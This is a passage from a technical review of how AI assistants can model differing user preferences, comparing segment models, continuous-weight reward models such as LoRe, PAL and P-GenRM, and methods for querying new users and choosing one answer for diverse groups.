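| Each person's own profile | 74% | 71% | 76% | 94% |
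| Best single attribute | 58% | 2% | 13% | – |
| All attributes together | 81% | 2% | 4% | – |

Two segments kept more than half of the information on the US opinion survey and the safety data. For the survey, the paper's main text gives 51 percent, but its detailed results give 56. Using two segments raised the share of correct predictions from 52.0 to 59.3 percent on the survey and from 71.8 to 75.6 percent on the safety data. Using past ratings raised it to 62.3 and 77.0 percent.

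Eight segments even did better than personal profiles on these two datasets, probably because the algorithm picks a segment's profile for how well it predicts, whereas nobody checks a personal profile against the ratings before using it. The 93 percent on the safety data is also inflated. The 160 people in that dataset made about 400 ratings each, and the algorithm used half of them on average to place a person, while the benchmark model was given at most 16.

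On hate speech, two segments predicted slightly worse than no information about the person, although personal profiles kept 76 percent. Sorensen and colleagues can't tell whether their search missed the best segments or people's disagreements about hate speech don't fall into a few types. In the moral judgment data, the "raters" are about 4,500 values, rights and duties, each with a set of judgments on various actions. Eight segments can't summarise them, but this is little evidence about whether eight segments could summarise people.

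The researchers also tested PRISM, their only dataset of choices between AI answers, where they had fewer than six choices per person. Accuracy was 56.6 percent without personal information, 60.2 percent with two segments and 56.2 percent with eight, with margins of error of up to about two points. These results are too noisy to show whether segments help.

### Segments compared with attributes

On every large dataset with attributes to compare, inferred segments predicted better than the best single attribute. Two segments were enough to beat country, the best attribute on the safety data. Four segments beat the importance of religion, the best attribute on the hate speech data, and political ideology, the best attribute on the survey.

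On the survey, though, four segments predicted answers only slightly better than ideology did, with 60.1 percent correct compared with 59.2 percent. Asking for someone's ideology takes one question, while the algorithm used roughly 35 answers on average to place a person in a segment. All eleven attributes together reached 61.0 percent, slightly more than eight segments. For a new user of a political survey, a few direct questions would probably be the better choice.

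The survey segments largely split people by ideology, although the algorithm had no data on anyone's ideology. One segment consisted mostly of self-described liberals and the other almost entirely of conservatives. On the safety data, by contrast, four segments cut across gender, age, race, education and country.

With two segments on the safety data, the main difference was how readily people called a conversation toxic. One profile begins with "High tolerance for offensive language and behavior" and the other with "Strong reaction to overt negativity or hate speech". Further down, the first lists "Focus on intent rather than impact" and the second "Prioritizes intention over impact", so that entry can't explain why the two segments disagree. A developer who read only one of the profiles might easily take it for a distinctive feature. (The paper's appendix prints the same two profiles for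 the opinion survey, apparently by mistake.)

### Three segments of people judging sexism

People in a segment that labels more texts as toxic may have stricter values, or they may just say yes more often. This ambiguity is greater in *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2026). In its English-language data, 348 annotators in 58 groups of six labelled tweets as sexist or not, and each group labelled its own batch of about 57 tweets.

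The researchers summarised each annotator by how often they said yes, how often they agreed with the majority of their group, and how evenly they split their labels between yes and no. The last number follows directly from the first, so the method really uses two facts about each person. It found three segments:

| | Annotators | Average yes rate | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low segment | 75 | 21.5% | 86.5% |
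| Middle segment | 224 | 43.8% | 86.8% |
| High segment | 49 | 63.5% | 72.4% |

Segment membership had no significant link to gender, age, ethnicity, education or country when each was tested separately. Annotators' yes rates differed too much to be explained only by some annotators having received more sexist tweets by chance. The rates varied by about 16 percentage points around their average, while random batches of 57 tweets would produce variation of about 6.5 points.

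However, the method does not record *which* tweets an annotator called sexist. Suppose one annotator flags only insults and another flags only jokes about women drivers. If each flags 12 of 57 tweets and agrees with their group equally often, the method puts them in the same segment.

### Models that overshoot their segment

Mohammadi and colleagues trained three copies of a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, each to label tweets as a different segment would. Before training, the copies gave the same label to 97 percent of tweets. Describing each segment in the prompt lowered this only to 79 percent, so it took training to make the copies differ much.

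How far the copies moved depended on the training data. The table compares each copy's yes rate with that of the annotators it was meant to represent:

| | Low segment | High segment |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 21.5% | 63.5% |
| Trained on the segment's own labels | 12.9% | 71.6% |
| Trained on its own labels plus shared examples | 21.4% | 64.6% |
| Then trained with DPO on disputed tweets | 1.5% | 95.3% |
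| DPO on disputed and undisputed tweets | 22.8% | 55.0% |

The shared examples were tweets on which the segments agreed, plus some with the majority label of all six annotators. The researchers then used DPO, the training method behind EM-DPO, on tweets where the segments disagreed, to train each copy to prefer its own segment's label over the opposite one. After this training, the copy for the low segment labeled almost no tweets as sexist, while the copy for the high segment labeled nearly all of them as sexist.

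Suppose, for example, that the low segment says yes to 20 of 100 tweets, and the high segment says yes to the same 20 and another 45. The segments disagree only on those 45, and the low segment says no to all of them. A model trained only on those 45 tweets has no examples of the low segment saying yes. Adding the tweets on which the segments agree restores the 20 yes labels.

Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that the copies need some shared signal to keep them close to their segments, but one of their results suggests that the choice of tweets matters at least as much. When they used another method that rewarded each copy only for matching its own segment, but on all tweets instead of just the disputed ones, the copies disagreed on 43 percent of tweets, compared with 94 percent after DPO on disputed tweets. With a heavier penalty for drifting from the starting model, the copies still disagreed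 on 73 percent.

The overshoot also appeared in Spanish and with a second language model, Qwen3-8B. In all four combinations of language and model, DPO on disputed tweets brought the yes rate to at most 1.5 percent for the low segment's copy and at least 95.3 percent for the high segment's.

A developer who checked only overall accuracy could miss the overshoot. The majority label from the three English copies of GPT-4.1 mini matched the annotators' majority on 86.6 percent of tweets after the overshoot, compared with 89.6 percent before it. On most tweets the two extreme copies gave opposite labels, so the middle copy decided the result. But an assistant that used the low segment's copy for a member of that segment would treat her as someone who finds almost nothing sexist.

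A segment's "majority" label can be unreliable because it may come from only one annotator. In the low segment, this was true for three quarters of the English test tweets that its annotators had labelled.

### Response style or shared values

Response style is a person's habitual way of using a rating scale, whatever the question. *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026) measures it by a person's average rating and how often they use the ends of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 5, Japanese participants averaged 2.70 and used the ends 26 percent of the time, while Italian participants averaged 1.97 and used the ends 48 percent of the time. Japanese participants gave higher ratings to both positive and negative descriptions, so clustering the raw ratings could separate the two groups even if they heard the music the same way.

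The usual correction subtracts each person's average rating and divides by the spread of her ratings, which leaves only the pattern of what she rated higher or lower. With yes-or-no labels, this may remove a real difference of opinion. An annotator who calls 64 percent of tweets sexist may have a habit of saying yes, or she may have a broad view of what counts as sexism. Pairwise choices avoid part of the problem, because someone who likes everything still has to pick one answer.

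Researchers can look for signs of a response style, such as a habit of agreeing with everything. *Why Network Segmentation Projects Fail* (2026) does this for an inferred group of 201 survey respondents who blamed nearly every one of twelve factors for failed computer-security projects. Only 12 of them gave the same answer to all twelve questions, which makes mindless agreement less likely. But the paper acknowledges that sincerely blaming every factor produces almost the same answers as agreeing with everything. Reversing some questions would help distinguish the two. For example, an annotator who says yes to both "Is this tweet sexist?" and "Is this tweet acceptable?" is probably agreeing out of habit.

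Another option is to group people by whether they agree on the same texts. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) do this for 40 datasets in 18 languages, using a measure that corrects for chance agreement. In one dataset of Nigerian Pidgin texts, the method sorted eleven annotators into segments of three, three and five. Such segments depend on which texts people labelled alike, so they are less likely to reflect only how often each person says yes.

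Belay and colleagues report better predictions from segments than from majority labels or from one model per annotator. However, they score the final predictions against the majority label, so the gain doesn't show that segments predict what individual members think. They also set the number of segments by the smallest number of annotators per text, not by how many distinct views the annotators hold.

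### Segments based on moral views

Lo, Araque and colleagues (2025), in *That is Unacceptable*, formed segments from a standard questionnaire rather than from the labels. Their 57 annotators answered questions about five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Clustering the answers produced a segment of 41 people and another of 16, who gave more weight to loyalty, authority and purity. The annotators also rated YouTube comments about six celebrities involved in controversies, from 1 (totally acceptable) to 4 (totally unacceptable).

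Both segments gave an average rating of 2.03, but their ratings differed significantly for four of the six celebrities. The smaller segment was stricter about comments on Ellen DeGeneres (2.27 against 2.05) and Halle Bailey, and more lenient about comments on the other four, including Andrew Tate (1.66 against 1.78). If one segment were simply stricter in general, all the differences would have gone in the same direction, so this pattern fits a difference in values better than a difference in response style.

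The evidence is still thin. The significance tests compare counts of ratings, but the smaller segment's ratings come from only 16 people, and a few of them could account for differences of this size. Moral scores were not significantly related to gender, age or whether the annotator was a student, a researcher or an activist. Only 2 of the 17 activists were in the smaller segment, compared with 11 of the 30 students, but in such a small sample that gap could be due to chance.

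### Segments based on views about fairness

In *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models*, Yokota and Nakao (2025) asked 837 people in the US to make 20 choices, each between two hypothetical AI systems that predict which job applicants an employer will hire. From these choices, they estimated how much each person valued four measures of accuracy and three of fairness, and then clustered the estimates.

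Two large segments, with 377 and 368 people, showed no particular preference about fairness and differed mainly over two measures of accuracy. Precision is the share of applicants marked as likely hires who were hired, and specificity is the share of rejected applicants whom the system had marked as unlikely hires. The first segment valued specificity and gave precision a negative weight, and the second did the reverse.

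These two segments could be an artefact. Both measures improve when a system wrongly recommends fewer people, so they tend to rise and fall together, and noise tends to push the estimated weights of correlated features in opposite directions. Twenty choices are also very few for estimating seven weights. Two mirror-image segments of almost equal size could therefore appear even if everyone valued the two measures equally.

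The remaining three segments, with 41, 29 and 22 people, did have clear preferences about fairness, and Yokota and Nakao found links between these segments and several attributes:

- In the segment of 41, 56 percent had more than five years of programming experience, compared with 35 percent of all participants. Members also tended to have more education. They favoured systems that recommend highly qualified applicants regardless of race.
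- In the segment of 29, 21 percent were not white, compared with 11 percent overall. That is only six people.
- In the segment of 22, 64 percent had high incomes, compared with 33 percent overall. Members were also more often older, non-white and less educated, and they favoured equal rates of positive predictions for Black and white applicants.

Gender and political affiliation had no notable link to any segment. The programming and income gaps are fairly large to be due to chance alone, but the researchers compared many attributes across five segments without testing for significance. An attribute could also be linked to a segment because some groups answered more erratically, which would produce more extreme estimates.

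### Testing whether members share values

Most of these studies test segments on more ratings of the same kind. A harder test would assign people to segments using some topics and predict their judgements on others. With the celebrity comments, researchers could form segments from the ratings for three celebrities and test them on the other three. A habit of saying yes would carry over to new topics, so the test should subtract each person's average rating and then measure which comments she finds worst. It could also use pairwise choices instead of ratings.

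Members' values should also last longer than one session. Researchers could question the same people again a few weeks later, using new texts, and check how many fall in the same segment. Some people will switch because of placement errors alone. If there are two segments and each session misplaces 20 percent of people, independently of the other session, only 68 percent will fall in the same segment twice, even if nobody's values change. In PRISM, *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found stable differences in what people reward, but estimates for individuals with short histories reproduced poorly.

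Finally, members of a segment should recognise themselves in its profile. Researchers could show each person her own segment's profile and another segment's, without saying which is which, and ask which fits her better. People readily accept vague descriptions of themselves, so asking whether a single profile fits would be too easy a test. Sorensen and colleagues gave Gemini a related task, matching each of two profiles to the predictions made from it, and Gemini was right 80 to 96 percent of the time. This shows that the predictions follow the profiles' wording, but the researchers left it to future work to ask people whether their profiles represent them.

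People's accounts of themselves also have limits. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, people's stated priorities had, on average, almost no relation to the text features chosen to represent them. Requests about length, however, did track how much people rewarded length. A profile that mentions a preference for short answers would therefore be a fairer test of recognition than one that mentions valuing clarity.

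## Placing users on continuous scales instead of in segments

A person can agree with one segment about some things and with another segment about others. The main alternative to segments allows for this by giving each user her own weights on a few shared utility functions, as GaSPK did for electricity tariffs:

$$u_h(x, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{hk}\, f_k(x, y)$$

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer, f₁ to f_K are the shared functions, and w_hk is user h's weight on function k. A segment model is the special case in which every user has one weight of 1 and the rest 0, so a single function gives each user's utilities.

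### A user who is 70 percent one type

Suppose type A wants short answers and slightly prefers a neutral tone, while type B wants long answers and strongly prefers a warm tone. Another user has a weight of 0.7 on A's function and 0.3 on B's. The table shows the utility gaps, with the choice probabilities in brackets:

| | Short over long | Warm over neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Type A | +2.0 (88%) | −0.5 (38%) |
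| Type B | −2.0 (12%) | +3.0 (95%) |
| 70% A, 30% B | +0.8 (69%) | +0.55 (63%) |

She sides with A on length but with B on tone, because B's utility gap on tone is six times as wide as A's.

Suppose she picks the short answer in seven of ten choices and the warm one in six of another ten. A mixture model that has learned both types exactly, and starts by assuming they are equally common, gives odds of more than 300,000 to 1 that she belongs to A. An assistant that relies on this model will give her neutral answers, although she prefers warm ones. It will also predict that she picks short answers 88 percent of the time instead of 69 percent.

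The developer could add a segment for people like her, but covering every blend of types this way would take a separate segment for each. If weights vary in steps of 10 percentage points, there are 11 possible blends of two types and 1,001 of five. The weighted sum covers all 1,001 with five functions and five numbers per user.

### Reward features

Barreto and colleagues use a set of functions shared by all users, which they call reward features. A language model takes a prompt and an answer and returns d numbers, one for each feature. A user's utility is a weighted sum of those numbers, with weights specific to that user. Training fits the features and the raters' weights together, using choices labeled with rater IDs.

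For a new user, the features stay fixed and the system fits only her d weights. This is ordinary logistic regression, so unlike mixture fitting, it has no inferior local optima. The weights can be negative and don't have to add up to one, so the model can represent a user who dislikes a feature or cares about it more than any of the original raters did.

A test of the method used artificial raters, who each liked or disliked each of 13 measurable properties of an answer, such as its length or its number of adverbs. The model learned its features from the raters' choices alone. With 32 features and ten choices from each of 500 new raters, it predicted about 70 percent of their other choices correctly. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, two language models from 2024, did no better than chance when given the same ten choices per rater in a prompt.

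A pooled model with personal weights fitted to its features predicted new users' choices no better than the pooled model alone, probably because properties that some people like and others dislike tend to cancel out in pooled training. Developers therefore need rater IDs when they train the shared functions, and can't just add personal weights afterwards.

These artificial raters suit the method because their utilities really are weighted sums. In another test, the researchers used eight or ten existing reward models as simulated users. For each one, they trained on the others and then fitted its weights from 50 choices. Reward features matched or beat the pooled model in most cases.

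Barreto and colleagues also advise collecting a fixed number of choices from as many raters as possible. This minimizes their bound on the error, because more choices from the same people reveal nothing about everyone else. A developer should still collect more than one choice per person, since a single choice can't show how a rater weighs several features.

### LoRe and PAL

LoRe (low-rank reward modelling), which Bose and colleagues proposed in 2025, has the same architecture. "Low-rank" means that a few shared functions, weighted differently for each user, can produce the whole table of utilities, which has a row for each user and a column for each answer. For 1,000 users and 10,000 answers, the table has 10 million entries, but with five shared functions it can be computed from 50,000 function values and 5,000 weights. LoRe's weights can't be negative and must add up to one, so each user's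 reward model is a weighted average of K basic reward models.

*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) restricts the weights in the same way. It takes embeddings from an existing language model and learns to map them into a space where distances reflect people's preferences. In one version, each user's ideal point is a blend of K prototype points, and she prefers answers that lie closer to it. In the other, the prototypes are functions of the prompt, so what a user wants can change with what she asks. Both versions fit only K weights for a new user.

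For a linear version of the ideal-point model, Chen and colleagues prove a bound on the error for new users. Up to constants and logarithms, it is:

$$\sqrt{\frac{D^2 + DK^2}{N}} + \sqrt{\frac{K}{m}}$$

Here D is the length of the embeddings, N is the number of training users and m is the number of choices the new user has made. The left-hand term is the error in what everyone shares, which more training users can reduce. The right-hand term is the error in the new user's own weights. It depends on the number of prototypes and not on D, which may be in the hundreds or thousands. With eight prototypes instead of two, she would have to make four times as many choices to keep that term the same.

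PAL with two prototypes predicted 91.6 percent of new users' choices between Reddit summaries after ten choices from each user, compared with 55.4 percent for a pooled model. In this version of the data, preferences are defined by summary length, with the majority preferring longer summaries and the minority shorter ones. Two segments would describe these users well, so the test doesn't show that a continuous scale helps. On real choices between AI-generated images, PAL beat the best existing model by 2.5 percentage points, but so did a version with a single prototype, which can't distinguish between users.

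Restricting the weights also limits which users the model can represent. No blend of types A and B has a utility gap above 2 in favour of short answers, so the model will always underestimate how strongly a user with a gap of 4 prefers them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL fails for users who lie outside the range of its prototypes.

Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, compared LoRe and PAL with a pooled model on users who were absent from the training data. The table shows how often each model ranked the preferred option first:

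| | Reddit summaries | PRISM | Titles of research papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices per new user, for fitting and testing | 100 | 14.5 | 49 |
| Pooled model | 73.7% | 64.5% | 85.0% |
| LoRe | 82.6% | 56.5% | 65.6% |
| PAL | 87.0% | 62.5% | 53.8% |

Both methods beat the pooled model on the summaries, where preferences were simple and stylistic, but did worse than it on titles and PRISM. A variant of LoRe that alternates between updating the functions and the weights did better, but it only matched the pooled model on titles and was still worse on PRISM. *P-GenRM* also reports that the pooled model beat PAL on a subset of PRISM, by 63.3 to 56.7 percent.

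The titles are a poor test of personal taste. The preferred title was the one the researcher gave her own paper, while the rejected title came from a different paper on a similar topic. A model can often pick the preferred title by checking which one fits the abstract, without knowing anything about the researcher.

### Borrowing from similar users

P-GenRM, from Alibaba, uses prototypes to find similar users instead of blending the prototypes. Given three of a user's past choices, the model describes what she probably wants from the current prompt, turns that description into scoring criteria, and scores the candidate answers. The system also keeps 50 prototypes, formed by clustering such descriptions. It finds the prototype nearest to the user, picks the most similar users around it, and scores the answers again according to their preferences. The final score is the average of the scores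 based on the user's own preferences plus the average of those based on the similar users' preferences.

The neighbours together count as much as the user herself, no matter how many choices she has made. Partial pooling would reduce their influence as she made more choices.

The table shows accuracy with different numbers of scorings, on subsets of PRISM and of Chatbot Arena, the voting site now called LM Arena:

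| Own scorings | Borrowed scorings | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| 16 | 0 | 73.9% | 66.7% |
| 32 | 0 | 75.6% | 67.7% |
| 16 | 8 | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| 16 | 16 | 72.6% | 64.6% |
| 0 | 8 | 66.9% | 57.7% |

Adding eight scorings borrowed from neighbours to 16 of the user's own helped about as much as adding 16 more of her own, so borrowing can save computing time. But borrowed scorings alone did much worse than a single scoring based on her own choices, and adding too many of them to her own cancelled the gain.

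The method also needs enough past choices from each user. On Chatbot Arena, it scored 59.8 percent with one past choice, 64.6 percent with two and 72.7 percent with three, while a pooled model scored 67.2 percent. Not personalising would therefore have worked better for users with only one or two past choices.

### Several tastes in one person

P-GenRM writes a new description for each prompt because people's criteria change with the situation. When one PRISM user asked for music recommendations, the model gave creativity 10 points out of 100. When the same user asked about moral responsibility, it left out creativity and gave openness to philosophical discussion 15 points.

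Fixed weights on a person's different tastes can't represent how her preferences change with the occasion. Suppose someone cooks healthy meals during the week and rich ones for dinner parties. On weekdays, she values steamed fish at 3, chocolate cake at −3 and a mediocre casserole at 0. For parties, she values the cake at 3, the fish at −3 and the casserole at 0. Averaging the two tastes equally gives all three dishes a utility of 0, although she would happily cook the fish or the cake on the right occasion and has no interest in the casserole.

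Liu and Dzyabura (2017), in *Capturing Heterogeneity Among Consumers with Multi-taste Preferences*, replace the sum with a maximum:

$$u_h(y) = \max_{k \in S_h} \beta_{hk} \cdot y$$

Here y lists a product's attributes, S_h is the set of tastes that person h has, and β_hk contains her weights on the attributes under taste k. The fish and the cake now have a utility of 3 and the casserole 0. Each person has some subset of the population's tastes, with her own variation on each, so two people can share a party taste but have completely different weekday tastes. A segment model would need a separate segment for every combination, or 15 segments for four tastes.

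The fitting procedure alternates between assigning each product a person chose to whichever of their tastes it has the highest value under and re-estimating the tastes. A product the person rejected counts as rejected under all their tastes, because its highest value can be low only if its value is low under every taste.

Liu and Dzyabura applied the model to recipes that people had saved on a cooking website, described by 84 attributes. They found four tastes, and most people had two or three of them. The model fitted the data better than models with one taste per person. Those models gave butter a weight close to zero, because it was attractive under some tastes and unattractive under others. The extra flexibility requires more data, because someone with 19 choices and three tastes has about six choices for each taste.

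### When users are diverse enough

The shared functions have to be estimated from the choices of people who blend them, which is possible only if people blend them differently. Suppose every user has weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and their choices imply a utility gap of 0.8 in favour of short answers. The gaps in the two functions could be 2 and −2, 0.8 and 0.8, or −1 and 5, among other pairs. If other users have weights of 0.3 and 0.7 and a gap of −0.8, only 2 and −2 fit both groups.

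Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, turned this idea into a formal condition in May 2026. Users' weights have to vary in every direction in which an error in the shared functions could change which answer is best for someone. It is enough, though not always necessary, that the following matrix has full rank:

$$G = \mathbb{E}_h\left[w_h w_h^\top\right]$$

When everyone has weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the determinant of G is 0.49 × 0.09 − 0.21² = 0, so G doesn't have full rank. If half the users instead have weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the determinant is 0.29² − 0.21² = 0.04, so G has full rank.

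Kang proves that if the condition holds, a system that always acts on its current best estimate loses a bounded total amount of utility, however long it runs. If the condition fails, the loss grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of choices. This could help explain why personalisation works in some studies but not others, including the tests by Rezk and colleagues.

The second half of the theorem may establish less than it appears to. The proof also assumes that the set of possible models is closed and bounded, and that under each model every user's best answer leads the next best by some minimum margin. As a result, two models that recommend different answers can't make arbitrarily similar predictions, so enough choices will always distinguish them. These assumptions alone therefore seem to guarantee the diversity condition, and Kang's result for data collected in advance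 relies only on them.

It still makes sense for a developer to check the rank of G, but it is hard to judge when users have little data, because noise makes estimated weights look diverse even when the true ones aren't. Kang's simulation of a running system had ten users and ten shared functions, and its losses had levelled off by 200,000 choices, or 20,000 per user.

### Eight methods compared

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on three datasets. A separate reward model for each person was a strong baseline. The best method that shared data between users beat this baseline by up to 6 percent. It learns an embedding for each user and trains a common reward model to predict choices both with and without that embedding.

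The datasets had only five to eight users each, with an average of roughly 9,000 to 42,000 choices per user. Individual models do well with so much data, so the main comparison provides little evidence about users with few recorded choices. Two of the three datasets were synthetic. The third contains real people's choices between summaries, but the annotators mostly agreed, and nearly all the methods performed about equally well on it.

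A smaller test is more relevant to users with little data. The researchers gave each method 30, 100 or 300 choices from a new user on one of the synthetic datasets. A network trained to infer preferences from a few examples came close to individual models trained on the full data. Giving the new user the reward model of the most similar existing user barely beat pooling. This is some evidence against assigning people to whichever known type fits best, but the dataset had only eight users, so there may have been no similar user to match.

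One artificial user agreed with the majority on only 33 percent of pairs. Her individual model captured her preferences, but the best shared method captured them only partly.

Personalisation can also damage abilities that everyone needs. Dong and colleagues took a reward model that was good at recognising safe answers and correct reasoning, and trained it further on individual users' choices. Its scores on safety and reasoning tests fell by up to 20 percent after training on the synthetic datasets, but stayed roughly stable after training on the summaries. This experiment retrained whole models, so the damage may be smaller when only a few weights are personal. Barreto and colleagues suggest adding hand-made features for qualities such as safety, and a developer could give such a feature the same weight for everyone.

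### From better predictions to better answers

A reward model that predicts a user's choices well still has to influence what the language model writes. Training a separate language model for every user is too expensive, so Rezk and colleagues studied reward-guided decoding, a cheaper method. The system adds the user's reward to the language model's own score for each possible next word and picks the word with the highest total.

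The first check was whether this combined score ranked users' preferred answers above the rejected ones. On the Reddit summaries, the rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the accuracy of the combined score was only 0.08 to 0.31, where 1 means both measures put the methods in the same order. Several personalised methods did worse than the language model alone. LoRe was an exception, with about 81 percent accuracy when combined with the language model.

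Ranking existing answers is different from writing new ones. For the research papers, Rezk and colleagues could compare generated titles with the ones the researchers had written. Word overlap with the real titles had a slightly negative correlation with reward-model accuracy, at −0.11 to −0.15. With the largest language model, the pooled reward model and LoRe differed by 19 percentage points in accuracy, but their titles had the same word overlap, 46.0 out of 100. The overlap was 45.5 without any reward model, and 48.9 when the prompt showed the language model a few of the user's relevant past choices.

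Reward models' scores are also an unreliable measure of the models' own effect. The pooled reward model scored the titles it had guided higher than unguided ones 99.9 percent of the time, even though the difference in overlap was tiny.

The decoding method may be at fault because it needs a reward for every unfinished sentence, although a reward model designed for that purpose had the same problem. Training the language model itself gave a more encouraging result for P-GenRM. It raised the average rating of a small Llama model's personalised answers from 2.95 to 3.35 on a scale from 1 to 5, while a much larger Llama model scored 3.16. However, other language models gave these ratings, so it isn't clear how much real users would notice.

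### When segments are still the better choice

A developer can check how much detail segments would lose by first fitting a continuous model and seeing whether users clump together. *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings* (Chen, Fuh and Tsai, 2026) fitted a low-rank model to the wine purchases of 23,721 customers of a Taiwanese online shop. Customers split into two distinct groups by their preference for bottles costing about $16 to $63. Preferences for some popular regions also split customers in two. But the correlation between liking Bordeaux and liking Burgundy was only 0.10, so a single division of customers would miss much of the variation. Some of the clumping may also come from the data, which record only whether a customer ever bought a type of wine.

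Even when users don't fall into distinct groups, a few segments are easier to check than a different blend of prototypes for every user. Testing the prototypes helps somewhat, because if they all rank a safe answer above a harmful one, so does every blend with non-negative weights. But a blend can also give its highest utility to an answer that no prototype ranks first. Suppose one prototype gives three answers utilities of 10, 0 and 6, and another gives them 0, 10 and 6. A user halfway between them gets 5, 5 and 6, so the assistant shows her the third answer. Testers who reviewed only each prototype's top answer would never have seen it. If weights can be negative, a blend may rank the harmful answer above the safe one even when every prototype ranks the safe one higher.

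Segments are also easier to describe, because each has one set of utilities that a developer can summarise in a profile. In a continuous model with free weights, the functions f₁ and f₂ give exactly the same predictions as f₁ + f₂ and f₁ − f₂ once the weights are adjusted, so the developer can't assume that a particular function stands for warmth or any other recognisable quality.

When a user has made very few choices, there may not be enough data to fit continuous weights. With 32 features and ten choices, infinitely many sets of weights usually reproduce every choice, so the fitted weights depend on the rule for picking among them, such as preferring small weights. Assigning a user to one of four segments takes much less data, although two choices may be too few even for that. Partial pooling is a compromise that pulls a user's fitted weights towards the average weights of their likely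 segment.

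## Acting on segments: new users, small groups and shared decisions

A segment model can serve someone who has never made a choice. The probability that she belongs to each segment starts at that segment's share of the population, and Bayes' rule updates it whenever she chooses. Good starting values matter because, as *Agentic-Priors* (2026) points out, an agent that has seen no choices acts on its initial belief alone.

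Suppose the train-booking assistant has found two segments. Savers are 25 percent of users and take the cheap train 75 percent of the time. Other users take it 15 percent of the time, so the overall figure is 30 percent. A new passenger then makes three trips:

| Her choices so far | Probability that she is a saver | Predicted probability of the cheap train |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 30% |
| Cheap | 63% | 53% |
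| Cheap, cheap | 89% | 69% |
| Cheap, cheap, direct | 71% | 58% |

Each cheap train she chooses multiplies the odds that she is a saver by 0.75/0.15 = 5, and each direct train multiplies them by 0.25/0.85, or about 0.29. The last column averages over the two segments instead of using only the more probable one.

### Acting, asking and handing back

A 71 percent probability is enough for some actions but not for others. Suppose the assistant is deciding which trains to list first, and the wrong order would make her scroll for an extra minute. It should list the cheap trains first, because that order is more likely to be right.

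Now suppose it could buy her an annual pass that is valid only on slow trains. The pass would save a saver $60 but cost anyone else $200. The expected result in dollars is:

$$0.71 \times 60 - 0.29 \times 200 \approx -15$$

The assistant shouldn't buy the pass on this evidence. It would need to be at least 200/260, or 77 percent, sure that she is a saver.

The assistant could also ask her. If she answers correctly, it buys the pass only when she would use it, for an expected gain of 0.71 × 60, or about $43. The question is worth asking unless she would pay more than that to avoid the time and annoyance of answering. Asking about the order of the list would save her only 17 seconds on average, and she might need that long to read the question and reply.

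*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) builds this comparison into a method called REVOIR. A language model lists what the user might want, weighs the possibilities, and simulates how they might answer a question. The assistant asks the question only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

The method also takes into account that users can correct mistakes. If the passenger could cancel the pass for $5, buying it at once would be worth about $41 to her. Asking would be worth $37 if the question cost her $6 in effort, so the assistant would do better to buy the pass and tell her. (This assumes that she reads the message.)

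In one test, an assistant had to prepare meals for users with hidden preferences, such as wanting non-dairy milk. When given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the hidden preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. Language models simulated the users, who may have been more patient and consistent than real people.

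An assistant that asks a question still makes the decision itself, whereas one that defers leaves the decision to someone else. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), deferring is most useful before the agent has committed to anything, and its value also depends on how well the other person would decide. Letting the passenger decide about the pass helps little if she can't understand the ticket conditions. *Vision* (2026) lists options in between, such as suggesting an action without carrying it out, choosing something reversible, or continuing to observe.

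All these calculations require that when a person is assigned to a segment with 71 percent probability, the assignment is right about 71 percent of the time. The certainty score in the tariff study didn't test this.

### Choosing what to ask

The passenger may not know how often she would use the pass, so an indirect question could work better, such as whether she would accept a 6 a.m. departure for a $10 discount. Suppose 90 percent of savers would say yes, but only 10 percent of other users would. A yes raises the probability that she is a saver from 71 to 96 percent, and a no lowers it to 21 percent. Either answer is enough to decide whether to buy the pass.

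Suppose instead that 50 percent of savers and 45 percent of others prefer a window seat. Her answer to a question about seats would move the probability to 73 or 69 percent. It would give some information about her segment but wouldn't affect this decision, because the probability stays below 77 percent either way.

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CAPE, a method that learns from earlier users which preferences tend to go together. It updates its estimates about a new user after each answer and can select the question that should reveal most about her. It then predicts all her preferences, including those the questions didn't cover. CAPE can use a mixture of user types, but the published results come from a version that places users on continuous scales.

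The researchers measured how well answers matched simulated users' preferences, on a scale where 0 is a generic answer and 100 is an answer written with full knowledge of the user. Answers that assumed average preferences scored 72 to 82, depending on the subject. Asking five questions with CAPE raised the scores to 77 to 87, so most of the improvement over a generic answer came from knowing what people usually want. A language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask its own questions scored lower than the answers that assumed average preferences in three of the four subjects.

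### One answer for everyone

Some systems can't adapt to each user. Suppose a city puts a chatbot on its website and has to choose one style of answer for all residents. The 70 percent of residents in segment A love long answers. The 30 percent in segment B prefer short ones and don't much like the chatbot in any style.

| | Utility for A | Utility for B | Average | Worst-off segment | Largest regret |
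|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 10 | 0 | **7.0** | 0 | 4 |
| Medium answers | 7 | 3 | 5.8 | 3 | **3** |
| Short answers | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | **4** | 6 |

A segment's regret is the utility it loses by not getting its favourite style. Each rule picks a different winner, shown in bold. Maximising the average gives B nothing. Compared with medium answers, helping the worst-off segment lowers A's utility by three points and raises B's by one. Minimising the largest regret keeps each segment's regret to three points or less.

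In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) applied the worst-off rule to language models. They inferred segments by hard assignment and trained a reward model for each. In every round of training, their algorithm found the segment served worst and trained the language model to score higher on that segment's reward model.

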